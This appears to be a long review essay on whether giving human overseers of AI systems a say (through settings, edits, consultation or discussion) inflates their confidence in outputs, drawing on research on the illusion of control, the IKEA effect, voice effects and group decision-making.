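People overestimate their influence when they act repeatedly and the result they want is common. In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) asked 78 students to try to light a bulb on a screen by pressing the space bar. Pressing it had no effect. In the rounds where students earned money each time the bulb lit up, they rated their control at 43 out of 100 when it lit up on 75 per cent of trials, and at 15 when it lit up on 25 per cent.

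The students also played a card game in which they won if the ace lay inside a marked zone. Their confidence was about 3.5 points out of 100 higher after they rotated the zone than when they could not rotate it. A prior hunch could explain this too, since students who suspected where the ace was would have moved the zone there. Confidence was also 2 points higher when students could have rotated the zone for free but did not.

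Much AI review is more like the bulb experiment than like a lottery. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, an overseer who adjusts its settings before every task will nearly always see a good result, whether or not the adjustments helped. She can't tell if they helped unless she sometimes leaves the settings alone. Her first few tasks may also have a lasting influence. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues replicated Langer and Roth's finding that early wins in a game of pure chance lead people to overrate their ability to predict it, though they found a smaller effect than they expected.

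But people may make this kind of error even without a say. Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control* describes experiments by Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo in which active participants decided which of 100 fictitious patients should get a drug that did nothing, while their yoked partners only watched the records. Participants who gave the drug to more patients believed in it more strongly, and so did the partners who watched them. By the same logic, an overseer who watches a colleague adjust the settings could overrate those settings as much as the colleague does.

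### Settings that do nothing

Most lottery players know they can't influence the draw, but people have good reason to think a placebo setting works. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings had random effects. An overseer who reacted this way would rewrite her instructions when she should doubt the system.

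A larger follow-up found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, showed 762 Americans a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a placebo slider that only shuffled them. The placebo slider in the 2018 study had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but the largest average difference between any two groups in the new study was about 0.13 points. The effect was also small among 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds.

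The original effect may not have been purely placebo. Vaccaro and colleagues showed 10 posts at a time, so moving even a useless slider brought up new posts to read. In the follow-up, people could keep scrolling for the full minute.

Hsu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining effect. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one, and a button that only swapped the first two threads made no real difference. People who used the placebo slider were slightly more likely to feel in control, and people who felt in control were more satisfied. The researchers infer that users expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. This is plausible, but they didn't measure expectations. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and fewer than a third did, so those who used it may have differed from the rest in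 ways the statistical adjustments missed.

Participants said whether they had enjoyed browsing and were satisfied with the final feed, but a person can enjoy a shuffled feed without being wrong about anything. The relevant false belief would be that the slider had sorted the posts by popularity, which neither question measured. Some people in the 2018 study came close to that belief, since they found ways to explain how posts that surprised them still fitted the setting.

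Other sham systems have changed what people believe about performance. Hsu and colleagues mention a meter that gave random readings of the emotion in people's writing, yet users judged it accurate. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) cites studies by Kosch and colleagues in which a supportive interface that did nothing led people to think they had performed better. But those people were misled by believing that a system was working for them, and the studies did not compare people who had a say in the system with people who had none.

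### From lotteries to AI review

The case that an illusion of control misleads overseers depends on four premises:

1. Making a choice leads people to expect more success, even if the choice has no effect.
2. Choosing settings or editing a plan for an AI system affects people in the same way.
3. The overseer therefore overestimates how much her contribution has improved the output.
4. Because she is too sure of the output, she checks it less carefully and misses errors.

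The lottery and box experiments are strong evidence against the idea that choice alone raises expectations. The argument could still work if it relied on involvement or on frequent success after repeated action, both of which are common in AI review.

The comparison with lotteries is weakest when overseers have real influence. Wohl and Enzle divide Langer's illusion into two errors: people mistake a chance event for a controllable one, and they believe that they themselves can control it. An overseer who can edit a plan or change a setting usually makes neither error, because the output does depend partly on what she does. Any mistake she makes would have to be about how much influence she has.

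People can underestimate their control as well as overestimate it. Collins points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that experiments on pure chance can only find overestimates, because nobody can believe they have less than no control. He describes a study by Gino, Sharek and Moore in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen with varying reliability. People overestimated their control when they had none or only 15 per cent, underestimated it when they had 85 per cent, and judged it correctly when it was complete. Journals have retracted other papers co-written by Gino over concerns about their data, and Moore states in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, on Many Co-Authors, that Gino handled all the data files for this one. He also reports that a new, preregistered replication of one of the paper's three studies largely reproduced the original results.

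The bets that Klusowski and colleagues recorded also hint at underestimation. When the numbers had different odds, people who could choose could raise their chance of winning to 60 per cent, compared with an average of 35 per cent for a random number. Yet they bet only 25 cents, against 20 cents for people who could not choose. They may have failed to appreciate the better odds, or they may have been reluctant to risk money.

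If overseers behave in the same way, they will overestimate the effect of their settings when it is small and underestimate it when it is large. Suppose a system's outputs are right 90 per cent of the time with default settings and 92 per cent of the time with an overseer's own. If she thinks her settings have raised the figure to 96 per cent, 2 points of her added confidence are warranted and 4 are inflation. Now suppose her settings raise the figure from 60 to 90 per cent, but she believes they raise it only to 80. Having a say has then raised her confidence by 10 points less than it raised accuracy, so inflation is −10 points.

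An overseer can also judge the size of her influence correctly but be wrong about where it applies. The office manager who edited the travel plan decided the order of the steps and the spending limit, but not the hotel dates. If her edits made her surer of the dates, she extended a justified belief about the parts she controlled to a part she didn't. A lottery has only one outcome, so lottery experiments can't show whether people do this.

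Lottery studies also cannot show whether overconfidence leads to careless checking, because a ticket holder can only wait for the draw, whereas an overseer can open the booking and read the dates. A direct test would ask overseers how many errors their settings had prevented and compare their answers with the real number. It would then check whether those who overestimated missed more of the errors researchers had planted.

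## Overvaluing work one has helped to make

An overseer can correctly judge how much she influenced an output and still overrate it because she helped make it. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. People value things they made themselves more than equivalent things made by others. If the effect extends to AI review, the office manager who edited the travel plan would rate the finished booking above an identical one she had no part in.

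Two older findings resemble the IKEA effect. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more merely because one owns it. Effort justification is the tendency to value an outcome more after working or suffering for it, even if one made nothing. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a dissertation on the IKEA effect, describes the classic demonstration by Aronson and Mills. Women went through an initiation before joining a discussion group, and the more embarrassing it was, the better they rated the same dull discussion. The IKEA effect differs in that it concerns work that results in a product, and it seems to depend on the work succeeding.

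### Boxes, origami and Lego

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) measured the effect with real money. In their box and origami experiments, participants bid for an item, and the researchers then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that price paid it and kept the item. Participants had no reason to bid more or less than the item was worth to them, because the bid determined only whether they bought it, not how much they paid.

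| Experiment | People | Average bid by makers | Average bid for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48, by people who received a ready-made box |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05, by other people for the same pieces |
| IKEA box, finished or not | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59, by people who had to stop before the last two steps |

In the first experiment, builders offered 63 per cent more for the box than non-builders did, and also liked it more (3.81 against 2.50 on a seven-point scale). The boxes were plain, black and identical, so builders could not adapt them to their own taste.

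The origami experiment had a kind of yoked control, since non-builders bid on the same pieces the builders had folded. Another group bid an average of $0.27 for pieces by experienced folders, so the novices valued their own attempts almost as highly as other people valued expert work. To check whether the novices knew their cranes were poor and were bidding out of sentiment, Norton and colleagues had another 14 students fold cranes and guess what the average student would bid for them. The guesses averaged $0.21 and the students' own bids $0.19. This suggests, from a very small sample, that the makers misjudged what their work was worth to others, which is closer to an overseer's mistake than fondness would be.

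In a Lego experiment with 118 students, each person bid on their own set and on a partner's. Some had built their set, some had received it ready-made, and some had built it and then taken it apart.

| What people did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |

Only people who had built their set and left it intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who took their set apart had spent longer on it and handled it more, so neither effort nor a feeling of ownership from touching it can easily explain why they valued it less.

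The results for the unfinished box suggest the same thing. People who had to stop two steps early offered less than half as much as those who finished, although they had all the parts and could easily have completed the box. But this experiment had no group with a ready-made box, so it can't show that people offer no premium for unfinished work. The bids also varied so widely that the size of the gap is uncertain.

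If people overvalue work they helped to make only when it succeeds, an overseer who discovers a serious error in the work may stop overvaluing it. An error she has not noticed would not have this effect, and most AI output looks finished whether or not it is right.

### Effort, competence or ownership

People valued dismantled Lego sets less than intact ones, so effort alone does not explain why they overvalue what they make. Norton and colleagues therefore combine effort with competence, arguing that people like to bring about a result they intended and that a finished object is proof that they can.

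The rival explanation is psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of legal ownership. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) says this feeling can develop through perceived control, intimate knowledge and self-investment. An overseer who configures a system, reads its drafts closely and spends an afternoon correcting them has all three.

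Experiments with adults and with children have led to different conclusions about how much ownership matters. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, reproduced the effect with adults and concluded that psychological ownership is a mechanism behind it. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, found that the effect emerges in children at about age five, when they are forming a concept of themselves. Among five- and six-year-olds, working harder did not make the effect larger, and feelings of ownership alone could not explain it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that people value what they make because they connect it with who they are.

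Pelled's meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, favours ownership as the explanation. Across 13 studies that measured people's sense of ownership, the more that making something increased this sense, the more it increased the value people put on what they had made. Differences in ownership accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between these studies. Changes in how people saw themselves did not predict the effect, but only four studies had measured them. Pelled excluded studies of children and suggests that age could explain the conflict with Marsh and colleagues' findings.

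The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, since ownership can contribute to the effect without being enough to produce it. The pattern across studies doesn't prove that ownership makes people value their work more, because the studies differed in many other ways, including what people made. Ownership is the best-supported explanation for adults, though it hasn't been established.

### How large the effect is

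Pelled pooled 45 studies of how making or designing a product changes the value people put on it. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.69. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is unrelated to d′, a reviewer's sensitivity. The first box experiment had an effect of about this size, since builders bid 30 cents more and bids within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 53 cents. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

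The true average is probably lower, because journals are more likely to publish striking results than weak ones. A standard correction for this bias reduced Pelled's estimate to 0.38, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.51. At 0.38, a maker would value the product more than a non-maker would about 61 per cent of the time. The effect remains, but it is modest, and many makers would not show it.

Pelled also divided the studies by whether people handled a physical product while making it and whether they could customise it.

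| Product | Without customisation | With customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.75 (0.56 to 0.95) | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| Digital | 0.29 (−0.02 to 0.59) | 0.63 (0.50 to 0.81) |

The figure for digital products without customisation matters most for AI review, because AI output is usually digital and many reviewers change little of it. Someone who accepts the default settings, starts a run and approves the result has customised nothing. The effect may be weaker for such products, but the evidence is inconclusive. The interval around the estimate of 0.29 includes both zero and the overall average of 0.57, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.63 fell just short of significance (p = .058). None of the four figures is corrected for publication bias.

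"Digital" is also a loose description of what these people made. Pelled lists eight studies in this category. In seven, participants 3D-printed an object such as a key chain or an egg cup, and in the eighth they put together an investment portfolio. Pelled remarks that "creating" a 3D-printed item merely meant pressing a button, which resembles asking a chatbot for a draft. But a printed egg cup is a poor substitute for a report that might contain a wrong figure.

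An overseer who chooses settings or rewrites passages is closer to the people who customised digital products, for whom the effect was 0.63. They designed things like T-shirts, skis and watches on a screen, and had good reason to value the results, since a watch in a person's favourite colours is better for that person. Some of the 0.63 is therefore not overvaluation. Likewise, a report that follows an overseer's preferred outline may suit her better than the default version and still contain the same wrong sales figure.

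### Managers who supervised an advertisement

The experiment closest to an overseer's situation involved managers rather than AI. In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998) studied why managers are reluctant to delegate. Buell (1997) described the study for Stanford's business school, where Jeffrey Pfeffer taught. The researchers recruited 282 MBA students to play managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but in fact every student played a manager.

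The more involved and in control the students felt, the more highly they rated the final advertisement, their own ability as managers, and the subordinate. Pfeffer attributes this to a desire for self-enhancement, which leads people to think better of work the more actively they took part in it.

The second finding was that observers who had no part in the work, and so no reason to flatter themselves, also thought an identical advertisement was better when they believed a supervisor had exercised more control over it. Pfeffer and colleagues call this the faith in supervision effect. Pfeffer thinks this faith is often misplaced, because close supervision can harm creative and intellectual work.

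A manager may therefore think highly of work she supervised both because she has a flattering view of her own part in it and because she believes that supervision generally improves work. That general belief could also affect people who rely on an overseer's approval. Suppose a company has a second reviewer check AI-written reports that a colleague has already edited. The second reviewer has put no effort into the reports and does not feel that they are his. But if he knows that his colleague supervised the work closely, he may still rate the reports too highly. The company could easily guard against this by not telling him about the supervision until he has finished his review.

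Both biases shrank when the researchers changed only the titles, from "supervisor" and "subordinate" to "team leader" and "team member". This suggests that the biases depend partly on how people understand their role. It is unclear whether the change would work for someone who supervises software, since calling a program a team member might also make people trust it more.

This evidence is stronger than the bids in one respect, because the students judged the quality of the work and not what they would pay for it. But the quality of an advertisement is largely a matter of opinion, and this one had no planted mistakes, so students could overrate it without overlooking anything. They also believed they were supervising a person, and some of their generosity may have come from goodwill towards that subordinate.

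### Images and ideas made with AI

Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, found the IKEA effect in images that people made with an AI system. In their online experiment with 174 people in Germany, participants valued the images more when the joint work had involved more human effort. This extends the effect to AI output, though people judge such images mainly by taste.

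Whether people feel that AI-assisted work is their own depends on what they did to produce it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like theirs and one that did not. Work did not feel like theirs when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. It did when they had led the work, gone through several rounds or rewritten the result, sometimes even if they could not have done the task without AI. People felt less ownership when they did not understand the output.

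Experiments suggest something similar. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts. *Vibe Interventions* summarises research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the generated text, but personalising the text for them was not enough. If ownership leads to overvaluing, an overseer who rewrites a draft is more likely to overvalue it than one who clicks "approve". But the rewriter has also read the draft more closely, so may catch more of its errors.

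*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compares creative work that people did with and without AI, and concludes that using AI reduces their love for the result. This may be because AI saves them effort. Whatever the reason, a reviewer of AI output may start out less attached to it than Norton's box builders were to their boxes.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, measured both felt ownership and expert-rated quality. They asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked alone. In the model-led group, each person wrote an idea of up to ten words, which the language model GPT-4.1 then rewrote and expanded. In a third group, the model asked questions that helped people develop their idea, and in a fourth it offered suggestions. The last group used an ordinary chatbot.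 Everyone could revise the final idea before submitting it, and four experts from a carmaker's innovation department rated all the ideas for originality and usefulness.

| Group | Felt ownership (1 to 7) | Experts' rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 6.11 | 2.68 |
| Model asked questions | 5.71 | 2.96 |
| Model made suggestions | 5.24 | 2.78 |
| Model rewrote the idea | 5.03 | 3.11 |
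| Ordinary chatbot | 4.99 | 2.70 |

A strong feeling that an idea is one's own is a poor guide to how good the idea is. People who worked alone felt the most ownership and produced the lowest-rated ideas, while the ideas that the model rewrote were rated highest. But the question group did well on both ownership and quality, and its ideas were significantly better than those of people who worked alone. The ordinary chatbot gave people neither much ownership nor better ideas. Maier and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when 640 people devised products for students and other students rated them.

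The mental effort people reported explained only 3 per cent of the variation in how much ownership they felt. People who received suggestions reported about as much mental effort as people who had no help, but their average ownership score was almost a point lower.

The table is not evidence of inflated confidence. One ownership item was whether people had made substantial contributions to the idea, and those who worked alone were right to agree. Participants did not rate how good their ideas were, but they did rate how creative they had been, and the averages ranged only from 4.63 to 5.09 out of 7. People who had worked alone were near the middle of that range, at 4.79, so they do not seem to have taken their strong sense of ownership as a sign of unusual talent.

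In a sample of 20 conversations from the model-led group, 90 per cent of the people accepted the model's rewrite without developing it further, even though they felt comparatively little ownership. People can therefore accept work uncritically without an IKEA effect, and a reviewer who feels detached from the work may approve it for lack of interest.

### From valuing work to missing its errors

Overvaluing work matters for oversight only if people who value the work more also catch fewer of its errors. The research on boxes, advertisements, images and ideas did not test this link, which is less obvious than it may seem.

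How much people like a piece of work, how much they would pay for it and how correct they judge it to be are three different measures. The office manager may like the itinerary because it puts the currency purchase first, as she wanted. She may also be willing to pay to keep it because starting again would be tedious. She could do both and still think the hotel dates are wrong.

Pelled's results are also a reason not to substitute one measure for another. Making a product increased how much people liked it and how much they valued it by the same average amount, 0.57 standard deviations, but studies with larger effects on liking did not reliably show larger effects on valuation. This comparison used only 17 studies and was imprecise, so the two effects may still be related. The meta-analysis did not include judged correctness, which resembles liking and valuation less than they resemble each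 other.

If the office manager's good opinion of the booking affects her review, she might demand stronger evidence before calling something wrong, which would raise her criterion but leave her sensitivity unchanged. Or she might stop reading sooner and miss errors she could easily have recognised. These problems need different remedies. Requiring her to check every date against the original request would help with the second, but might do little if she sees a discrepancy and explains it away.

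Her attachment could also improve the review. People often take more care over work that carries their name. Having helped shape the plan, she also knows what it was supposed to achieve, so she may notice a departure from her intentions that a stranger would accept. We can't tell from the IKEA effect alone which tendency is stronger.

The nearest evidence comes from *From Use to Oversight* (2026), in which people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant whose suggestions included faulty ones planted by the researchers. Participants who received an explanation of the system's structure understood it better, but they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and their letters had more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect the explanation made the assistant seem more competent than it was. Participants with and without the explanation reported a strong sense of ownership and control, which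 the researchers attribute largely to being able to write and edit the text themselves.

Strong ownership therefore did not stop people from accepting errors, and something other than ownership probably caused the difference between the groups. But the experiment did not vary ownership, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors in letters that felt less like their own.

To find out, researchers could have one group edit AI-written reports and give each edited report to a yoked control who had not worked on it. Both groups would rate how much they liked the report, what they would pay to keep it and how likely each factual statement was to be correct. They would then look for planted errors. If the editors offered more money than the controls but gave the same probabilities and caught as many errors, the IKEA effect would be real but harmless to oversight. Some errors should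 be in passages the editors rewrote and others in passages they left alone, since editors may be proud of their own sentences but not of the model's.

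## Being heard and talking it over

An overseer can also have a say when her employer asks for her view before choosing a system's settings, or when she talks through a doubtful output with a colleague. In either case, she may not control or make anything, so the illusion of control and the IKEA effect need not apply.

### The voice effect

People judge a procedure fairer when they have had a chance to give their view. Psychologists call this the voice effect, and it is a central finding of research on procedural justice, which studies how fair people think a decision process is, regardless of the outcome. People may value speaking because it could influence the result (the instrumental explanation) or because being heard shows that those in charge take them seriously (the non-instrumental explanation).

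Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the two explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and others had no chance to speak. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than did those who had no chance to speak, which the hope of changing the goal can't explain. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

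The students who spoke after the decision knew that the goal was fixed, so theirs was not a placebo say. They felt more fairly treated without believing anything false. The same can be true of an overseer whose employer consults her about a system and then changes nothing. She makes a mistake only if she takes the consultation as a sign that the system's output is correct. The 1990 experiment can't show whether people make that mistake, because a goal for a task has no correct value.

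### When someone asks and then ignores the answer

Asking for people's views can backfire. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011) paired participants as "principals" and "agents". The agent had 12 points, worth $1.50 each, and could transfer any number of them. The principal received two points for each point transferred. One of five rules determined what a transfer cost the agent, and both players first picked the rule they preferred. The principal could then pay to learn the agent's choice, but could still impose a different rule. One agent said, "Being consulted gives me a voice in their decision."

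| What the principal did | Share of principals | Average transfer (consulted and followed = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the agent and followed the choice | 22.5% | 100 |
| Did not consult the agent | 53% | 72 |
| Consulted the agent and did not follow the choice | 24.5% | 54 |

Agents whose principal asked for their choice and then rejected it gave about a quarter less than agents whose principal never consulted them. Part of this gap could exist because the rejected agents were less generous to begin with, since principals saw the agents' choices before rejecting them. The researchers could use the players' initial choices to adjust for such differences.

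The transfers measured goodwill towards the person who asked, which is different from trust in a machine's accuracy. Still, the result suggests that giving people a say without influence can have opposite effects, depending on whether they notice they have no influence. Some users of the social media feeds were more satisfied with a slider that did nothing, but they had no clear sign that it didn't work. An overseer who corrects the same mistake every week and sees it return has clear evidence that the corrections have no effect.

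Her trust may then fall, and it isn't clear whether that would help her catch errors. She might read the output more suspiciously, or she might stop reporting the errors she finds, which would then do as much harm as the ones she misses. Researchers who study organisations use the term "pseudo voice" for inviting input with no intention of considering it, and argue that employees who notice it speak up less.

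### Does taking part improve the work?

The voice effect concerns attitudes. Management researchers have long asked whether participation also improves results. In 1994 John Wagner reanalysed one review of the evidence and compared it with ten others. The reviews had appeared to conflict, but he concluded that all eleven supported the view that participation can raise both performance and satisfaction. The average effects were so small that he doubted their practical importance.

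Research on software is closer to the case of AI because users help shape a system they will later work with. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that participation had minimal to moderate benefits, which were stronger for attitudes and behaviour than for productivity. They suspect that much of the effect on attitudes arises because academics and consultants have long told everyone that participation matters. An earlier analysis of 25 studies, Hwang and Thorn's *The effect of user engagement on system success* (1999), did not find this gap between attitudes and behaviour on one side and productivity on the other.

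Two further meta-analyses had opposite results. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Productivity and Satisfaction of Democratic and Autocratic Leadership* (1994) found that members of democratically led groups were more satisfied, but no more productive overall. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) covers 36 studies of quality circles, small groups of employees who meet regularly to solve problems in their own work, and found a larger gain in performance than in attitudes.

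| What people took part in | Effect on satisfaction and other attitudes | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions at work (11 reviews) | Small | Small |
| Groups with a democratic leader | Moderate | None overall |
| Quality circles (36 studies) | Small | Moderate |
| Building information systems (25 studies) | Moderate | Moderate, for system quality |
| Building information systems (82 studies) | Stronger than on productivity | Weaker than on attitudes |

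So participation doesn't reliably please people more than it helps them. The exception is the quality circle, whose members spend their meetings looking for faults. An overseer who chooses the tone and layout of AI-written reports also takes part, but that task doesn't direct her attention to errors.

In *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) collected correlations between user involvement and measures of success from 86 studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.64 for user satisfaction, from 0.12 to 0.61 for system quality, and from −0.47 to 0.51 for finishing on time and within budget. Of the 133 correlations, 123 were positive, and Abelein and colleagues recommend involving users as much as possible.

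That count overstates the case because it includes only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out studies that found no clear relationship. Some of the studies also measured system quality by asking people to rate the system, and users who had helped design it may have been generous. Bano and Zowghi (2015), in *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success*, note that empirical results have not always been positive. In an older study, *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems* (1981), helping to design a tool for strategic decisions had some effect on managers' attitudes but gave them no advantage in the quality of their decisions.

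The best evidence on the other side is a field experiment, because correlations can't show causation. In *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, researchers randomly gave 144 payroll clerks different amounts of say in the design of a data-entry screen. The more say the clerks had, the fairer they found the procedure and the more satisfied they were with the outcome. Their objectively measured performance also improved. Clerks who expected to use the screen soon were more committed to the task and performed better too, so motivation may explain part of the benefit. If so, an overseer with a real say might read more carefully, though the experiment didn't test that.

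### Choosing one's own forecasting model

Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, gave people one of two versions of a forecasting program. In the first, users could change the look of the screen, try several statistical models and pick one. In the second, the program picked the best model itself, and the researchers told users why this was an advantage. Both groups then saw the forecast as a point on a graph, which they could accept or move with the mouse. Both therefore had outcome control, but only the first group had process control.

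Users who had chosen the model were much more satisfied with their forecasts, although those forecasts were slightly less accurate overall. Neither version seemed noticeably easier to use or more useful, so the extra satisfaction probably didn't come just from having a better tool.

The small overall difference combines two large ones. In about half the cases, users chose a model with a high forecast error. When they chose a model close to the best, their final forecasts were far more accurate than those of people for whom the program had chosen. This is puzzling because the second group always started from the best model. People who hadn't chosen their model may have been more willing to adjust its forecast in ways that made it less accurate. Or people who can recognise a good model may simply be better forecasters. Lawrence and colleagues could have separated these explanations by including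 yoked controls who received a good model that someone else had picked.

Having a say clearly raised satisfaction here without raising accuracy, though this doesn't establish that it inflated confidence. The result also suggests a remedy, which is to let people choose only among models that someone has already checked.

### Talking it over

*Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies that were mainly about confidence. Participants discussed a decision with other people and then made the final choice alone. Some predicted the results of sports events, and others considered dilemmas in which a person must choose between a safe option and a risky one.

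Discussion made people more confident in their decisions, but their sports predictions were no more accurate and their confidence was no better calibrated. Their resolution, the degree to which they were more confident when right than when wrong, did not improve either.

Most participants hardly wavered on hearing a good argument for the other side, as they should have if discussion raised their confidence by teaching them something. Even those who faced unanimous disagreement often kept their choice and lost no confidence. Heath and Gonzalez propose that discussion makes people surer by making them explain themselves. In their third study, people who built a case for their choice without talking to anyone also grew more confident, though they describe this test as preliminary.

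Many organisations require reviewers to write down their reasons for approving something. If the explanation is right, this safeguard could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. A reviewer who has to write "the figures match the source" might go back and check the figures, or might just become surer that they match.

Later research has found the same rise in confidence, but the findings on accuracy are less consistent. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, had 105 pairs answer general-knowledge questions under three conditions. People answered twice alone, saw their partner's answer and confidence before answering again, or talked and agreed on a joint answer. The first condition controls for the effect of answering twice.

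Talking produced the most accurate answers overall. It also raised confidence, especially in pairs where both people were confident by temperament. Pairs of unconfident people gained as much accuracy from seeing each other's answers as from talking. Two similar earlier studies found that confidence rose but accuracy didn't, possibly because the confident people in them were no more likely to be right than the others. Blanchard and colleagues also note that when partners' confidence converges, the less confident partner's confidence usually rises more than the other's falls. The pair's average confidence can therefore rise before either partner has offered an argument.

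Discussion has improved accuracy elsewhere too. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of the tallest building, and their estimates became more accurate after an online discussion. Grillos (2021), in *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, reports an experiment with 570 people in Nairobi in which, as the title suggests, the benefit of participation depended on deliberation.

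Koriat (2015) offers the most useful way to reconcile these results. Discussion makes pairs more accurate on questions that most people answer correctly, but less accurate and more confident in their mistakes on questions that most people get wrong. This happens because the more confident member tends to prevail, and people tend to be more confident when they hold the common view, whether or not it is true.

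A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter in AI review. Suppose that two reviewers discuss each output, that they form their first impressions independently, and that the more confident reviewer's view always prevails. For an obvious error that 70 per cent of reviewers notice, the one who noticed it is usually more confident. The pair then misses the error only if both overlooked it, which happens 9 per cent of the time, so discussion raises detection from 70 to 91 per cent. For a subtle error that only 30 per cent notice, the one who overlooked it is more confident. The pair then catches the error only if both noticed it, so discussion cuts detection from 30 to 9 per cent.

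Real pairs will be less extreme, and even a hesitant person may win the argument if she can point to a wrong date on the page. But most reviewers overlook fluent, plausible falsehoods, and AI systems produce many of them.

In four studies of pairs estimating quantities, Minson and colleagues (2011) found that discussion improved accuracy more than trading numbers alone. People yielded more to their partner, and became more accurate, when they asked about the basis of their partner's estimate than when they explained their own. This fits the idea that people gain confidence from explaining themselves and information from asking. Long-standing dance partners who estimated their own competition scores gained nothing from each other, because both were too optimistic. Two reviewers who helped configure the same system could likewise share a bias.

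The added confidence can later lead people to discount outside advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Minson and Mueller in which pairs at first made better estimates than individuals. That advantage disappeared when participants could revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The pairs were too sure of their answers to make proper use of this input, which would have made them significantly more accurate. A pair of overseers might likewise dismiss a warning from a third person or an automated check.

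### A fair procedure and a correct output

Giving people a say can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Courts let both parties speak before judgment, and few people would abolish that right if they learned that judges reached equally good verdicts without it. Hearing people out treats them as having a stake in the decision, and it may make them more willing to cooperate with a ruling that goes against them. On this view, the office manager's employer should ask her opinion of the travel agent software because she has to work with it and answer for its bookings.

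The argument is persuasive, but it applies most directly to the people a decision affects. A patient or loan applicant has a claim to be heard whether or not they are good at finding errors. An overseer, however, has a job to do on their behalf. If a bank tells its regulator that staff help configure its lending model, the regulator learns something about how the bank treats its staff, but not how many wrong refusals they catch.

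It helps when the losing party in a dispute accepts a fair ruling, because disputes have to end. But an overseer who is just as ready to accept an output could let a wrong one through.

People distinguish to some extent between a procedure and its result. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) write that the fairness of the procedure matters more to how people judge the institution behind a decision, while the fairness of the outcome matters more to their satisfaction with the result. An overseer may therefore think better of her employer for consulting her and be no surer of the system's output. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld write about perceived fairness, and an outcome that people find fair can still contain a factual mistake. The office manager could truthfully call the planning process fair even though the hotel was booked for the wrong week.

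He and King conclude from the software studies that developers should design participation to suit their goal. Developers should make users feel psychologically involved if they want acceptance, and use participation to obtain knowledge they lack if they want a better product. An organisation that wants both from its overseers could ask them separately whether the procedure was fair and how likely a particular output is to be correct. It would then check only the answers about correctness against errors it had planted.

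## Permission to adjust or override an algorithm

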